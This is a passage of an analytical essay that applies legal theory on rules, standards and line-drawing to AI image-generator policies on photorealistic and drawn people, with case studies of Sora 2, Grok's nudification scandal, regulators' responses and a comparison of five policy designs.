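A platform that can't measure realism can still write either a rule, whose content is fixed before anyone acts, or a standard, whose content someone works out case by case afterwards. A rule might specify how large the eyes must be relative to the face for a portrait to count as a cartoon, while a standard might forbid pictures that "could reasonably pass for a photograph".

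In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between the two as an economic one. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to settle the details beforehand. Standards are usually harder to apply, both for people working out what they may do and for whoever later judges what they did. A rule is therefore more attractive the more often people have to apply it, since it only has to be written once.

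In its simplest form the comparison gives a break-even point. If N is the number of cases, a rule costs its price of creation plus N times the price of applying it, and the same goes for a standard. The totals are equal when

N = (cost of making the rule − cost of making the standard) / (cost of applying the standard − cost of applying the rule)

With more cases than that, the rule is cheaper.

Suppose a detailed rule about style would cost a platform $400,000, including research and test pictures, while a standard would cost $40,000. Human reviewers cost 40 cents per picture if they have to think about a standard and 10 cents if they can follow a checklist. The rule costs $360,000 more up front but saves 30 cents per picture, so it breaks even after 360,000 / 0.30 = 1.2 million pictures. At a million pictures a day, the platform would reach that number on the second day.

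Suppose an AI model does the reviewing, and applying the standard costs 0.4 cents per picture while applying the rule costs 0.3 cents. Because the difference is only a tenth of a cent, the break-even point rises to 360 million pictures, or almost a year at the same rate. A rule about AI pictures may not last that long. OpenAI replaced Sora 2's limit on uploads of photorealistic people in less than six months. If the model could apply both the standard and the rule for the same price, the standard would always be cheaper overall.

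These figures are invented, and they leave out a cost that Kaplow counts, the time people spend working out what the policy means for them. If a vague standard costs each creator an extra 20 cents' worth of time per picture, the difference in the cost of use is 20.1 cents, the break-even point drops to about 1.8 million pictures, and the rule again pays for itself on the second day. Using a model to review pictures doesn't by itself reduce the time creators spend guessing what the policy means. Because creators bear that cost and the platform doesn't, the platform may well choose a standard even when a rule would be cheaper overall.

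Kaplow also separates when a policy gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule can be as detailed as its author likes. People often call rules crude and standards sensitive because they compare a simple rule with a careful application of a standard. A rule that dealt with proportions and skin separately could settle Image C in advance. Patreon's list of features doesn't settle a picture like C, so the reviewer has to supply the missing content afterwards. In practice the list is a standard, though it looks like a detailed rule.

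### Dimmers and light switches

The law professor Adam Kolber is more concerned with how much changes when someone crosses a line than with where the line goes. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), he calls a law smooth if the output changes gradually when the input does, as with a dimmer switch. A law is bumpy if a gradual change in the input sometimes makes no difference and sometimes makes a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch.

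Some American states punish drug dealing more severely within 1,000 feet of a school. Arkansas can add ten years in prison. A dealer 100 feet from the school faces the same increase as one 900 feet away, but a dealer at 1,001 feet avoids it. Kolber calls the gap between what people deserve and what such a law gives them "rounding error".

Both rules and standards can be smooth or bumpy. A flat $100 fine for exceeding 60 miles per hour is a bumpy rule, while a fine of $10 for each mile per hour above 60 is a much smoother one. A law against driving at an "unsafe speed" is a standard, and it could carry a flat fine or one that increases with the danger.

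Smoothing a rule changes who is harmed by measurement errors. Suppose a radar gun reads 2 miles per hour too high. A driver doing 59 is recorded at 61 and wrongly fined $100 under the flat fine, but only $10 under the sliding one. A driver doing 80 is recorded at 82, which doesn't change the flat fine but adds $20 to the sliding one. The bumpy law therefore makes a few large mistakes, all close to the line, while the smooth law makes many small ones. Because people agree poorly about how realistic a picture is, a policy that concentrates large mistakes on disputed pictures is at a disadvantage.

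From Kolber's point of view, the argument from blending is weakest at step 1, which makes everything depend on whether a style-based exception allows a picture or refuses it. A platform that responded to doubtful pictures by degrees, for instance by labeling some of them, would still have arbitrary lines, but less would depend on them.

Kolber thinks a bumpy law may be worth having if it is easier to apply, leaves officials less discretion or gives people clearer notice. A style-based exception largely loses the last two advantages close to the line, where reviewers have to use their discretion and creators have little notice of what they will decide.

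### Drawing lines in the dark

Being able to measure a continuum may not be enough to draw a line on it. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines a hundred women standing in order of height and asks where the tall women begin. Height is easy to measure, but the task is hopeless without knowing what "tall" is for, such as reaching a top shelf or playing professional basketball.

Kolber thinks American jurors often face a task like this. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian may be guilty of manslaughter or, if the driving was reckless enough, of murder. In many states the difference is whether the driver showed "extreme indifference to the value of human life". An appeals court in Washington state thought the phrase needed no definition, because the facts of each case would illustrate its meaning. Kolber objects that jurors can't apply the law to the facts until they know roughly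 where the law draws the line.

Courts could help by telling jurors the sentencing range for each verdict, which they usually don't do. If jurors knew that manslaughter carried up to ten years in that state and murder at least eleven, they could ask whether this driver deserved more than ten. The traditional objection is that sentencing is the judge's job, and that jurors who knew the sentence might acquit a guilty person to avoid it. Kolber answers that jurors without this information add little except noise to very high-stakes decisions.

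Moderators deciding whether a picture is "photorealistic" are in a similar position, unless someone tells them why the distinction matters. If the policy is meant to prevent deception, they can ask whether someone scrolling past would believe the scene really happened, and for Image C the answer is no. If it is meant to protect people's likenesses, they can ask whether acquaintances would recognise the person, and for Image C the answer is yes. Two policies can therefore classify the same portrait differently without being inconsistent.

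This makes it risky to move a definition from one policy to another. Kolber criticises judges who borrow a line from another jurisdiction without checking whether crossing it has the same consequences in both places. Patreon took a similar risk when it extended its list of hyperrealistic features from adult content to teen safety and violent works, because a list that suits one of these purposes may not suit the others.

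Knowing the consequences could also bias a moderator. One who knows that the label "hyperrealistic" will cost a popular creator a month's income may become too quick to classify images as drawings. This is the juror problem again, and a reason to tell moderators the purpose of the distinction first and the penalty only if they need it.

### Can anyone put the middle cases in order?

A policy that responds by degrees seems to require knowing how photographic a picture is. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, argue that cases in the middle generally can't be ranked, which is why courts treat an agreement as either a contract or not, and an act as either self-defence or not. If they are right, Kolber's project fails for most of law, and pictures can't be placed on a single scale of realism.

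They borrow an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. Suppose that a thousand people scattered around Hyde Park and six angry people shouting outside a government building are both borderline crowds. When a seventh person joins the six, they become more of a crowd than before, but still not clearly more of a crowd than the thousand. If the six and the thousand had been exactly equal, the seven would clearly be more of a crowd than the thousand. So the two original groups weren't equal, and neither was more of a crowd than the other. Being a crowd depends on both number and density, and nothing determines how much of one makes up for less of the other.

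The same is true of hybrid portraits. Image C has cartoon proportions and photographic skin. Many people would be unable to say whether it is more photographic than a portrait with normal proportions and painted skin. If C's eyes were made slightly smaller, it would be more photographic than before, but people would probably still be unable to rank it against the other portrait. The continuum in step 2 of the argument from blending is a space with several dimensions, and a slider follows only one path through it.

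Counting features doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a reviewer ranks three portraits, X, Y and Z, on three features.

| Feature | Most photographic | Middle | Least photographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions | X | Y | Z |
| Skin | Y | Z | X |
| Lighting | Z | X | Y |

Portrait X is more photographic than portrait Y in proportions and lighting, Y is more photographic than Z in proportions and skin, and Z is more photographic than X in skin and lighting. Ranking the portraits by which is more photographic on most features is therefore circular. This is the voting paradox from social choice theory, with features in place of voters, and Katz and Sandroni think something like it lies behind much of the law's preference for either/or decisions.

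Their example is a hiring committee with about six vacancies and a hundred candidates. The members agree on rejecting ninety and accepting three, but they disagree about the other seven. The committee can defend hiring three people or ten. Hiring any number in between would require it to rank the seven, and different reasonable methods would produce different rankings.

Katz and Sandroni also point out how strange a compromise can seem as a verdict. In their simplified version of Bush v. Canfield, a Connecticut case from 1818, a buyer paid $5,000 in advance for $10,000 worth of goods. The goods' market value then fell to $7,000, and the seller failed to deliver. The buyer wanted the $5,000 back, but the seller offered only $2,000, because the buyer would have lost $3,000 if the deal had gone through. The court sided with the buyer. Both arguments have merit, and the parties might sensibly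 have settled for $3,500. But Katz and Sandroni think that most people, asked for the right answer, feel that it must be one or the other, even if they can't say which.

Katz and Sandroni have a good case against treating realism as a single quantity. A classifier can score one hybrid 0.62 and another 0.58, but the order may reflect only how its training weighted skin against proportions. But this doesn't mean that a platform has only two options.

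A rule's purpose can provide a way to rank pictures that the word "photorealistic" does not. If the purpose is to prevent deception, researchers could show both portraits to a few hundred people and ask whether they believe the scene happened. If 40 percent believe one picture and 3 percent the other, the first is more deceptive to those viewers, even if people disagree about how realistic its skin looks. The percentages would change with the audience and the viewing time, but the ranking would still matter for at least one of the reasons behind the exception. A survey of belief would not help to rank pictures by concerns about likeness, where the consent of the person depicted matters more than what viewers think.

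A platform can also put all the disputed pictures in a middle category for hybrids, without ranking them. Similarly, a hiring committee that disagrees about seven candidates could give each a temporary contract without deciding who is fourth best. A middle category creates two borders instead of one, and people will argue about both. But the outcomes on either side of each border differ less, so a mistake has smaller consequences.

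Some outcomes are hard to divide into degrees. Avlana Eisenberg, another contributor to the same journal issue, is willing to assume that smoother criminal law would be better, but doubts how far it can go. The editors' summary lists the difference between prison and any other punishment, and the stigma of a conviction, as obstacles. Image generators face a similar obstacle, since a company either gives the user the picture or doesn't. A website that hosts finished work has more options, because it can also decide how to present a picture and who gets to see it.

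### When a model applies the policy

Hart and Kaplow were writing about people who interpret the law. An AI model can now read a policy, look at a picture and decide whether the policy permits it. This removes much of the extra expense of standards, at least for the company.

Sora 2 had a checker of this kind, a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" that helped to check the finished video after ordinary classifiers had screened the request. OpenAI described the monitor as "custom-trained to reason about content policies". An ordinary classifier learns a border from labelled examples, so the company has to retrain it when the policy changes. In principle, a model that reasons about the policy's text can work from the new wording, including any explanation of what the policy is for.

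OpenAI tested Sora 2's safeguards on videos made from thousands of adversarial prompts. The results cover the whole system, including the ordinary classifiers, so they don't show how much the monitor contributed.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Sexual content showing a real adult's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
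| Other adult sexual content | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Graphic violence | 95.1% | 97.0% |

These figures are good, but they measure accuracy against OpenAI's own grading. They don't show whether the system would have given the same answer for two nearly identical videos, or for the same video twice. Because they are averages, they also don't show how it treated hybrids.

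One clear advantage of a model is consistency. A large platform may employ thousands of moderators, each with a slightly different idea of what looks real, so the decision on a creator's image depends on who reviews it. A single model applies the same standard to everybody, but it also repeats the same mistakes. If it gives too little weight to proportions, it will misjudge every portrait like Image C, whereas a mixed group of moderators would have got some of them right.

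A model may also give different answers about the same image, because many systems generate their words partly at random. If a model blocks a certain hybrid image 80 percent of the time, two separate checks will disagree 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The company can remove the randomness or store the first decision and reuse it, but an update to the model may still change the answer.

A platform that stores its decisions can sensibly reuse one for an exact copy of a picture, and probably for a copy that differs by a few pixels. But if it also treats every near-copy like the picture before it, it follows the reasoning of the sorites paradox. A decision to allow the flat cartoon would spread along the series in invisible steps until it covered the photograph. If the photograph had arrived first, the decision to block it would have spread back to the cartoon. The platform has to stop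 reusing the decision at some point, and that point is another arbitrary line.

### Judgement in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has been giving its models more room for judgement in general. Its Model Spec publicly describes how it wants them to behave. OpenAI explained in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that a useful public document "has to do more than just list rules", and then revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should understand human values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

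The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec still contains rules. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries, which work like rules, and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action, which works like a standard. OpenAI also retired much of its "style guidance", but that covered the models' manner rather than drawn or photographic pictures.

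*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Model Spec that describes the difficulty. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases that people "did not fully anticipate", while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions to the model.

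A model with this training might have to enforce a policy against photorealistic people. The policy's author probably didn't anticipate image C, and a literal reading doesn't settle it, so the model has to consider what the policy is for. Image A is plainly photorealistic, so the policy covers it even though the invented commuter is harmless. A model that allowed it for being harmless would be overruling the policy and, in Schauer's terms, turning the rule into a rule of thumb. The hard part is getting a model to use judgement on C without also using it on A.

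Examples could help if they cover difficult cases. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined" answers, meaning that every consideration supports the same answer, so they don't teach a model how to handle such cases. A style policy would have the same problem if it illustrated "photorealistic" with a passport photo and a stick figure. Explaining why C falls on one side of the line would be more useful than many examples like those. It is unclear whether OpenAI's image checkers follow the Model Spec at all, because the company hasn't published the text they apply.

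### What cheap judgement costs in predictability

Whether a standard applied by a model is better than a rule depends largely on how much a wrong guess harms the person who made the picture. Someone whose request a generator refuses has usually lost only a minute and can ask for something else, so it hardly matters that they couldn't have predicted the refusal. For generators, a standard is probably worth the lost predictability, provided that the refusal has no further consequences, such as a suspended account.

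A creator on Patreon may spend weeks on a series of pictures before finding out that a reviewer considers them hyperrealistic. That creator needs to know beforehand how the pictures will be classified, and so does anyone who could go to prison over a picture. No amount of money saved on reviewers would justify letting a model decide after the fact what a criminal law prohibits.

A platform could reduce the problem by letting creators submit a sketch or sample and get a binding answer from its model before they start. This would reduce the guessing that, in Kaplow's analysis, makes a standard burdensome to follow. It would also help people who want to make images that are only just allowed, so the platform would have to limit how often anyone could ask. That seems acceptable for professional creators with verified accounts, but less so for anonymous users.

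Reducing the effort needed to judge harm also weakens the case for using style at all. Schauer and Zeckhauser's defence of proxies makes most sense when the harm itself takes a lot of effort to judge. If a model can assess directly whether a picture is likely to deceive people, first checking whether it is photorealistic adds a step that can go wrong. But a model can use only the information it is given, and a picture rarely shows whether the person in it agreed to appear, whether the scene really happened or where the user plans to post it. Style can be hard to classify, but it is visible in the picture.

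## Policies that depend less on style

A platform that relies less on how a picture looks has to check something else, and most of the alternatives are harder to see. The five designs compared below differ in what the platform has to find out and in who suffers when it is wrong.

### One rule for every style

The simplest change is to remove the exception for drawings. YouTube's nudity policy already treats real, illustrated and animated material alike, as does section 1466A in American criminal law. Under such a rule, moderators only have to identify what an image shows, so Image C gets the same decision however realistic a reviewer finds its skin.

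The platform still has to choose which of its two old rules to apply to all images. The photographic rule would stop illustrators from drawing some subjects that were previously allowed, while the rule for drawings would let users make lifelike images that were previously restricted.

A rule against all pictures of children, real or drawn, can make a classifier look better while making users worse off. Most of the false alarms in OpenAI's test of Sora were drawn children, and under such a rule, refusing them would have been correct. A classifier that flagged every child in the test, along with the same 43 adults, would have had a precision of 98 percent (2,639 / 2,682) instead of 81 percent, even though it refused every drawn child.

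A rule that applies equally to all styles may still be enforced unevenly. Qu and colleagues found that safety classifiers tend to miss unsafe subjects in painted form. The written rule would therefore cover people harmed by drawings but give them little protection. Boundary testing with the same subject in several styles would expose the problem.

### Treating doubtful pictures as photographs

A platform can also keep the exception but limit it to pictures that are clearly drawn. The classifier then has to detect when a picture's style is unclear, as well as distinguish drawings from photorealistic pictures. OpenAI has used similar safety margins for other purposes. Its 2025 image classifier labelled people of unclear age as children. OpenAI also found that its Images 2.5 models fell short of the "High" capability threshold for biological risk, but applied the safeguards for that level anyway.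 It has not published a similar margin for style.

How wide the margin should be depends on which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability that a picture is one the restriction is meant to cover, M the harm of wrongly allowing it, and R the harm of wrongly refusing it. Refusing does less expected harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × R, which is the same as p > R / (R + M)

If wrongly allowing a picture is as bad as wrongly refusing one, the platform should refuse a picture when the probability that allowing it would be a mistake is above 0.50. The threshold falls to 0.20 if wrongly allowing a picture is four times as bad, and to 0.01 if it is 99 times as bad.

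Nobody can measure p exactly for a hybrid, but the share of people who call it photographic is a usable substitute. In the invented contrast set, 30 percent of people called Image C photographic. The platform would therefore allow C if it considered wrongly allowing an image as bad as wrongly refusing one, and refuse C if it considered wrongly allowing four times worse.

A margin moves the border between drawings and photorealistic pictures without removing it. In the commuter series, the classifier's score doesn't fall to 0.20 until the style strength is just above 0.78, while nine out of ten people already called the portrait a cartoon at 0.7. The platform would therefore refuse some pictures that almost everyone considers drawings, but it would let few lifelike ones through.

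Portrait painters, 3D animators and others who work in realistic styles would bear most of the burden. Someone humiliated by a flat cartoon would not be helped, because the image is clearly a drawing.

### Testing for the harm: Grok before January 2026

The third design is based on harm instead of style. The criteria are whether viewers can identify a real person in the picture, whether that person consented, and whether the picture would deceive anyone. The image tools of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, show how much such a rule depends on enforcement.

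xAI's (2025) acceptable use policy, which took effect on January 2 of that year, had no clause about style. It prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", violating someone's privacy and sexualising children. Users also had to avoid misleading people about the nature and source of images.

xAI's practice was looser. When the company launched its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, it included a "spicy" mode for provocative material. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that users could generally depict real people and celebrities, with some restrictions, and that xAI's exact safeguards were unclear.

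Grok also has an account on X, Musk's social network, where users can send it requests in public posts. According to Fortune (2026), in late December 2025 it began granting large numbers of requests to alter pictures other people had posted, including requests to sexualise women. The results were public, so they spread easily. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly reports that 53 percent of the material contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81 percent of those images showed people who presented as women. Some of the victims were children, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

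### What xAI changed

On January 9, 2026, xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported. Subscribers could still make the same kinds of pictures as before.

On January 14, the company announced two further limits in a statement quoted by DW. Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whoever asked. X would also stop all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever such pictures were illegal. The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports the next day that the block on editing was not yet working.

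Neither limit mentioned style or consent, so a swimwear model who wanted to edit her own photograph would get the same refusal as a stranger who wanted to undress her. xAI had no easy way to check consent, so in effect it assumed that consent was missing whenever the picture showed a real person. That is also a proxy, although a much closer one than photographic appearance. The second limit also depended on the user's location, which makes no difference to the person in the picture.

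The current policy, which SpaceXSI (2026) publishes on xAI's website, took effect on August 14. It forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering anyone's likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context. It separately forbids deceptive impersonation and portraying people in a false light. It still has no exception for drawings.

It is unclear when the company added the clause on nudifying. The new wording is more precise, but the 2025 policy already covered privacy violations and pornographic likenesses, so many of the December pictures arguably broke it. The larger failure was in enforcing the policy. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

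### How regulators responded

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called the new limits "a welcome development" but kept the case open. By October 14, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had found an unrelated weakness in X's age checks for pornography, which X fixed, and had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had not issued a provisional finding. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

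Ofcom's investigation covers Grok only as part of X. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because the law did not cover that form of generation. The service used to make a picture could therefore matter more than the picture's content.

SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the "avalanche" of pictures "shocking" and said the state would investigate. The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports, and the investigation was still unfinished in early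 December.

European lawmakers added a ban on nudification apps to the AI Act. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead the work, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. The ban took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban, which prohibits AI systems that make "realistic" images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A provider breaks the law if it intended its system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks adequate safeguards. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

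The ban therefore depends on identity and consent, but also on style. Europe's data protection authorities had described the problem in the same way in a joint statement, quoted by Biometric Update, about "realistic images and videos" of people made without their knowledge and consent. A visibly painted sexual picture of a named woman probably falls outside the European ban, but SpaceXSI's policy forbids it.

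A harm test also works least well for private individuals, who most need it. A model may recognise a president but not somebody's neighbour, and it has to rely on what the user says about consent, as OpenAI did in Sora's final months. Deception is easier to predict from the picture, but a caption added later can turn an obvious joke into a false report.

### Where the picture came from

A platform could avoid some of the guesswork about style by checking whether someone made the picture from a photograph of a real person. Japan's Supreme Court upheld a conviction over computer graphics of a child on a similar basis, although the graphics also had to resemble the child. OpenAI's 2025 rule against editing uploaded pictures of photorealistic children depended partly on where the picture came from, too.

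The company that runs the generator is in the best position to apply this test because it receives the photograph. A website that hosts the finished picture may have only the cartoon. Records attached to the file can help. OpenAI adds metadata in an industry format called C2PA, which software can use to show where a picture came from. It also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to make the record more durable. But a record that ChatGPT made a picture doesn't establish that the person in it agreed to it.

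An origin test has to apply only to the photograph a user supplied. If it covered training data, almost every output would fail, since generators learn from vast numbers of photographs. But this means the test can miss images of famous people, because a model that has learned a politician's face can draw it from a typed name. A generator usually needs a photograph to produce a good likeness of a private person. An origin test therefore protects private people better than public ones, while a test that relies on recognising faces does the opposite.

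The people this policy wrongly flags are mostly using their own pictures. For example, someone who wants a watercolour of their late grandfather has to start from a photograph of him, and he can no longer consent.

### Changing the picture instead of refusing it

The fifth design gives the platform more than two responses. It can label a picture, show it to fewer people or alter it.

Limiting distribution would have been a good fit for Grok, because much of the damage came from pictures that appeared automatically in public threads. A private picture can still be abusive, and the person who made it can still post it, but they have to choose to do so. Labels mainly help against deception and do little for someone humiliated by a picture.

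Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, changes the style of some pictures to avoid producing photorealistic images of public figures. *Why are my generated images defaulting to cartoon style?* explains that if the company's system is moderately confident that a user has asked for a public figure, it produces a "stylized" or artistic picture, so the user still gets an image. The company says that requests for an artist's style can also produce cartoons, but it explains the mechanism only for public figures. It does not give the confidence levels or describe what happens above and below them.

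Stability AI's system estimates who is in the picture and then chooses the style, whereas a style-based exception starts with the style. The system therefore doesn't have to classify images that blend styles to make the decision.

The switch makes sense only if a cartoon does much less harm than a photorealistic picture. Some invented costs show how much less.

| Response | Harm if the user asked for a public figure | Harm if the user did not |
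|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic picture | 100 | 0 |
| Cartoon | 15 | 4 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 |

If q is the probability that the user asked for a public figure, the expected harm is 100q for the photorealistic picture, 15q + 4(1 − q) for the cartoon and 10(1 − q) for a refusal. The cartoon has the lowest expected harm when q is between about 4.5 and 29 percent. The system should produce the photorealistic picture below that range and refuse above it.

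If the cartoon's harm rises from 15 to 60 and the other harm values stay the same, there is no longer a range of q in which the cartoon is the best response. At q = 1/11, about 9 percent, all three responses do equal harm. At any other value, either the photorealistic picture or the refusal does less harm than the cartoon. A middle response is therefore useful only when it removes much of the harm.

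Showing a politician taking a bribe in a cartoon instead of a fake photo probably removes most of the harm, because few people would take the drawing as evidence. But a cartoon meant to degrade someone may be nearly as harmful as a photorealistic picture. Stability AI says that the stylised version blends artistic elements with "recognizable features", so people can still tell who it shows. The company's approach treats deception as the main danger and doesn't address the subject's consent.

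Switching to a cartoon also works only if nobody restyles it afterwards. Some users will get a cartoon by mistake, perhaps because their invented detective shares a name with a senator. They will be annoyed, but less than if they had got no image, especially if the system explains the switch.

### The five designs applied to the four images

In this example, a platform starts by refusing photorealistic pictures of people and allowing drawn ones, then tries each design in turn. Nobody in the four test images has given consent. Under the example's harm test, the platform refuses a picture of an identifiable person who hasn't consented if that person is a private individual or the picture could deceive viewers.

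| Design | A: invented commuter, photographic | B: flat cartoon of a politician | C: private person, cartoon proportions, photographic skin | D: photographic politician in a painted street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same rule, strict version | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1. Same rule, lenient version | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 2. Doubt counts as photographic | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
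| 3. Test of harm | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Probably refuse, since viewers may think the politician posed |
| 4. Test of origin | Allow | Allow, unless the user uploaded a photograph | Probably refuse, since the likeness probably came from a photograph | Depends on whether the user uploaded a photograph |
| 5. Graded response | Allow with a label | Allow | Keep private until the person consents | Add a label or repaint the figure |

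Image C was the hardest picture to classify by style, but it is fairly easy to judge by harm and origin. It shows a recognisable private person who hasn't agreed to it, whatever the size of the eyes. Image D is now the difficult one, because two people could upload identical copies, one made from a press photograph and the other from the politician's name, and an origin test would give different results for them.

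A safety margin doesn't help with A, because its style is clear. If the platform objected to photorealistic people because they might be real, only a policy that checks whether the person is real can exempt the commuter. Even then, the platform has to establish that the commuter is invented, which may be impossible from the finished picture alone.

Repainting the politician in D would make the picture much like B and remove the risk of deception. But an artist who chose the contrast between photograph and paint would reasonably say that the platform had ruined the work.

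### Artists, parents and the people in the pictures

Artists have a strong objection to the first two designs, because both can block harmless work. Riccio and colleagues found that nudity filters already block some contemporary art. A lower threshold would block more, and realist painters could avoid this only by painting less realistically. Tests of harm or origin interfere less with style, but they can require paperwork that portraitists and caricaturists have never needed, such as consent forms, which politicians would usually refuse to sign for a caricature that mocks them.

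In *Content policy clarification*, a mother named Julie asked on Google's developer forum about a business she was planning, in which parents would upload photographs of their own children and receive framed superhero illustrations. The generator had accepted all 24 of her attempts with pictures of her own children, but she wanted to know whether hidden limits might appear when she had more customers.

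According to the reply, written on Google's behalf, the service "generally complies" with the company's policy if users have the rights to the photographs. But Google does not certify individual uses, and it adds safety filters "where necessary". Julie's own tests can't rule out occasional refusals. If a filter refused one in twenty such photographs at random, 24 attempts in a row would still succeed 29 percent of the time (0.95^24). She might not find out about the filter until after customers had paid.

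An origin test would count against her business, since every illustration begins with a photograph of a real child. A harm test would probably allow it, because the parents consent and nobody would mistake a comic-book hero for a record of a real event. But the platform would have to trust that the person uploading the photograph was the parent, and someone with bad intentions would claim to be one too. A sensible compromise would be to let parents restyle ordinary family pictures while checking the results strictly for sexual or violent content. Wrongly allowing a picture could harm a child far more than a wrong refusal, which would leave a parent without a present.

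People depicted without consent also have reason to object to policies that act only after publication. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament.

The phrase "associated with" covers several kinds of evidence. The researchers found manipulated images of eight members, all women, online at the time. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which showed a politician's biography or portrait beside links to image-altering tools. Other cases involved forum requests or old search results whose content might never have existed. The one-in-six figure therefore measures exposure to this trade, and many fewer of the women had a fake picture online at the time.

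Shultz and colleagues object that European rules leave victims to find the pictures and report them, and that the strongest duties apply to the largest platforms while most of the harm is on small sites. They want regulators to judge success by how many pictures they prevent, instead of how many they remove. A generator can help by refusing the request. But its policy doesn't apply to someone who runs an open model at home, and a stricter rule on ChatGPT would limit what its users can make without affecting most of the websites in the study.

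### Severe harms and satire

These objections conflict partly because they concern different subjects. The threshold formula explains why a platform might use more than one design. Wrongly allowing a sexual picture of a real person may cause lasting harm, since copies can survive after a website removes the original. Wrongly refusing a harmless request usually does much less harm. M is then far larger than R, so the platform should refuse even on slight suspicion. Style should make little difference, because the harm doesn't depend on whether the picture looks like a photograph. This case suits one rule for every style, with a wide margin for doubts about age, identity or consent.

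Political satire involves a different balance of harms. A wrongly refused cartoon may be worthless a week later, when the story is no longer news, and a filter that refuses many cartoons restricts public debate. The harm to prevent is mainly deception, which a platform can often reduce by labelling the picture or making it look less like a photograph, without refusing it. Stability AI's switch is therefore a good fit for rules on satire but a poor fit for rules on sexual abuse.

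Test results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 show a similar contrast, whether or not OpenAI planned it. The company tested its main model with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures.

| Subject of the hostile prompts | Harmless picture produced | Forbidden picture blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |

The difference may arise because political requests often have an acceptable version that the model can produce instead, while sexual requests often don't. OpenAI does not explain it, and the two groups of prompts may simply have differed in how adversarial they were. The table also doesn't show how many of the harmless pictures would have been useful to an honest satirist.

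Policies should also require consent for an intimate picture of anyone, including a politician, but not for an ordinary political cartoon, because that would let the target veto the cartoon. A harm test for satire should instead rely on whether the picture deceives people.

Some pictures are both sexual and political. A user may call a drawn sexual picture of a minister satire, and will sometimes be right. The platform must then decide which rule takes priority. If satire comes first, anyone can avoid the stricter rule by choosing a political target. If the sexual-content rule comes first, the platform will refuse some real satire, including crude caricature of a kind much older than photography. Shultz and colleagues' findings support putting the sexual-content rule first. Of the 50 politicians they identified, 46 were women, so women would probably be harmed most if satire came first.
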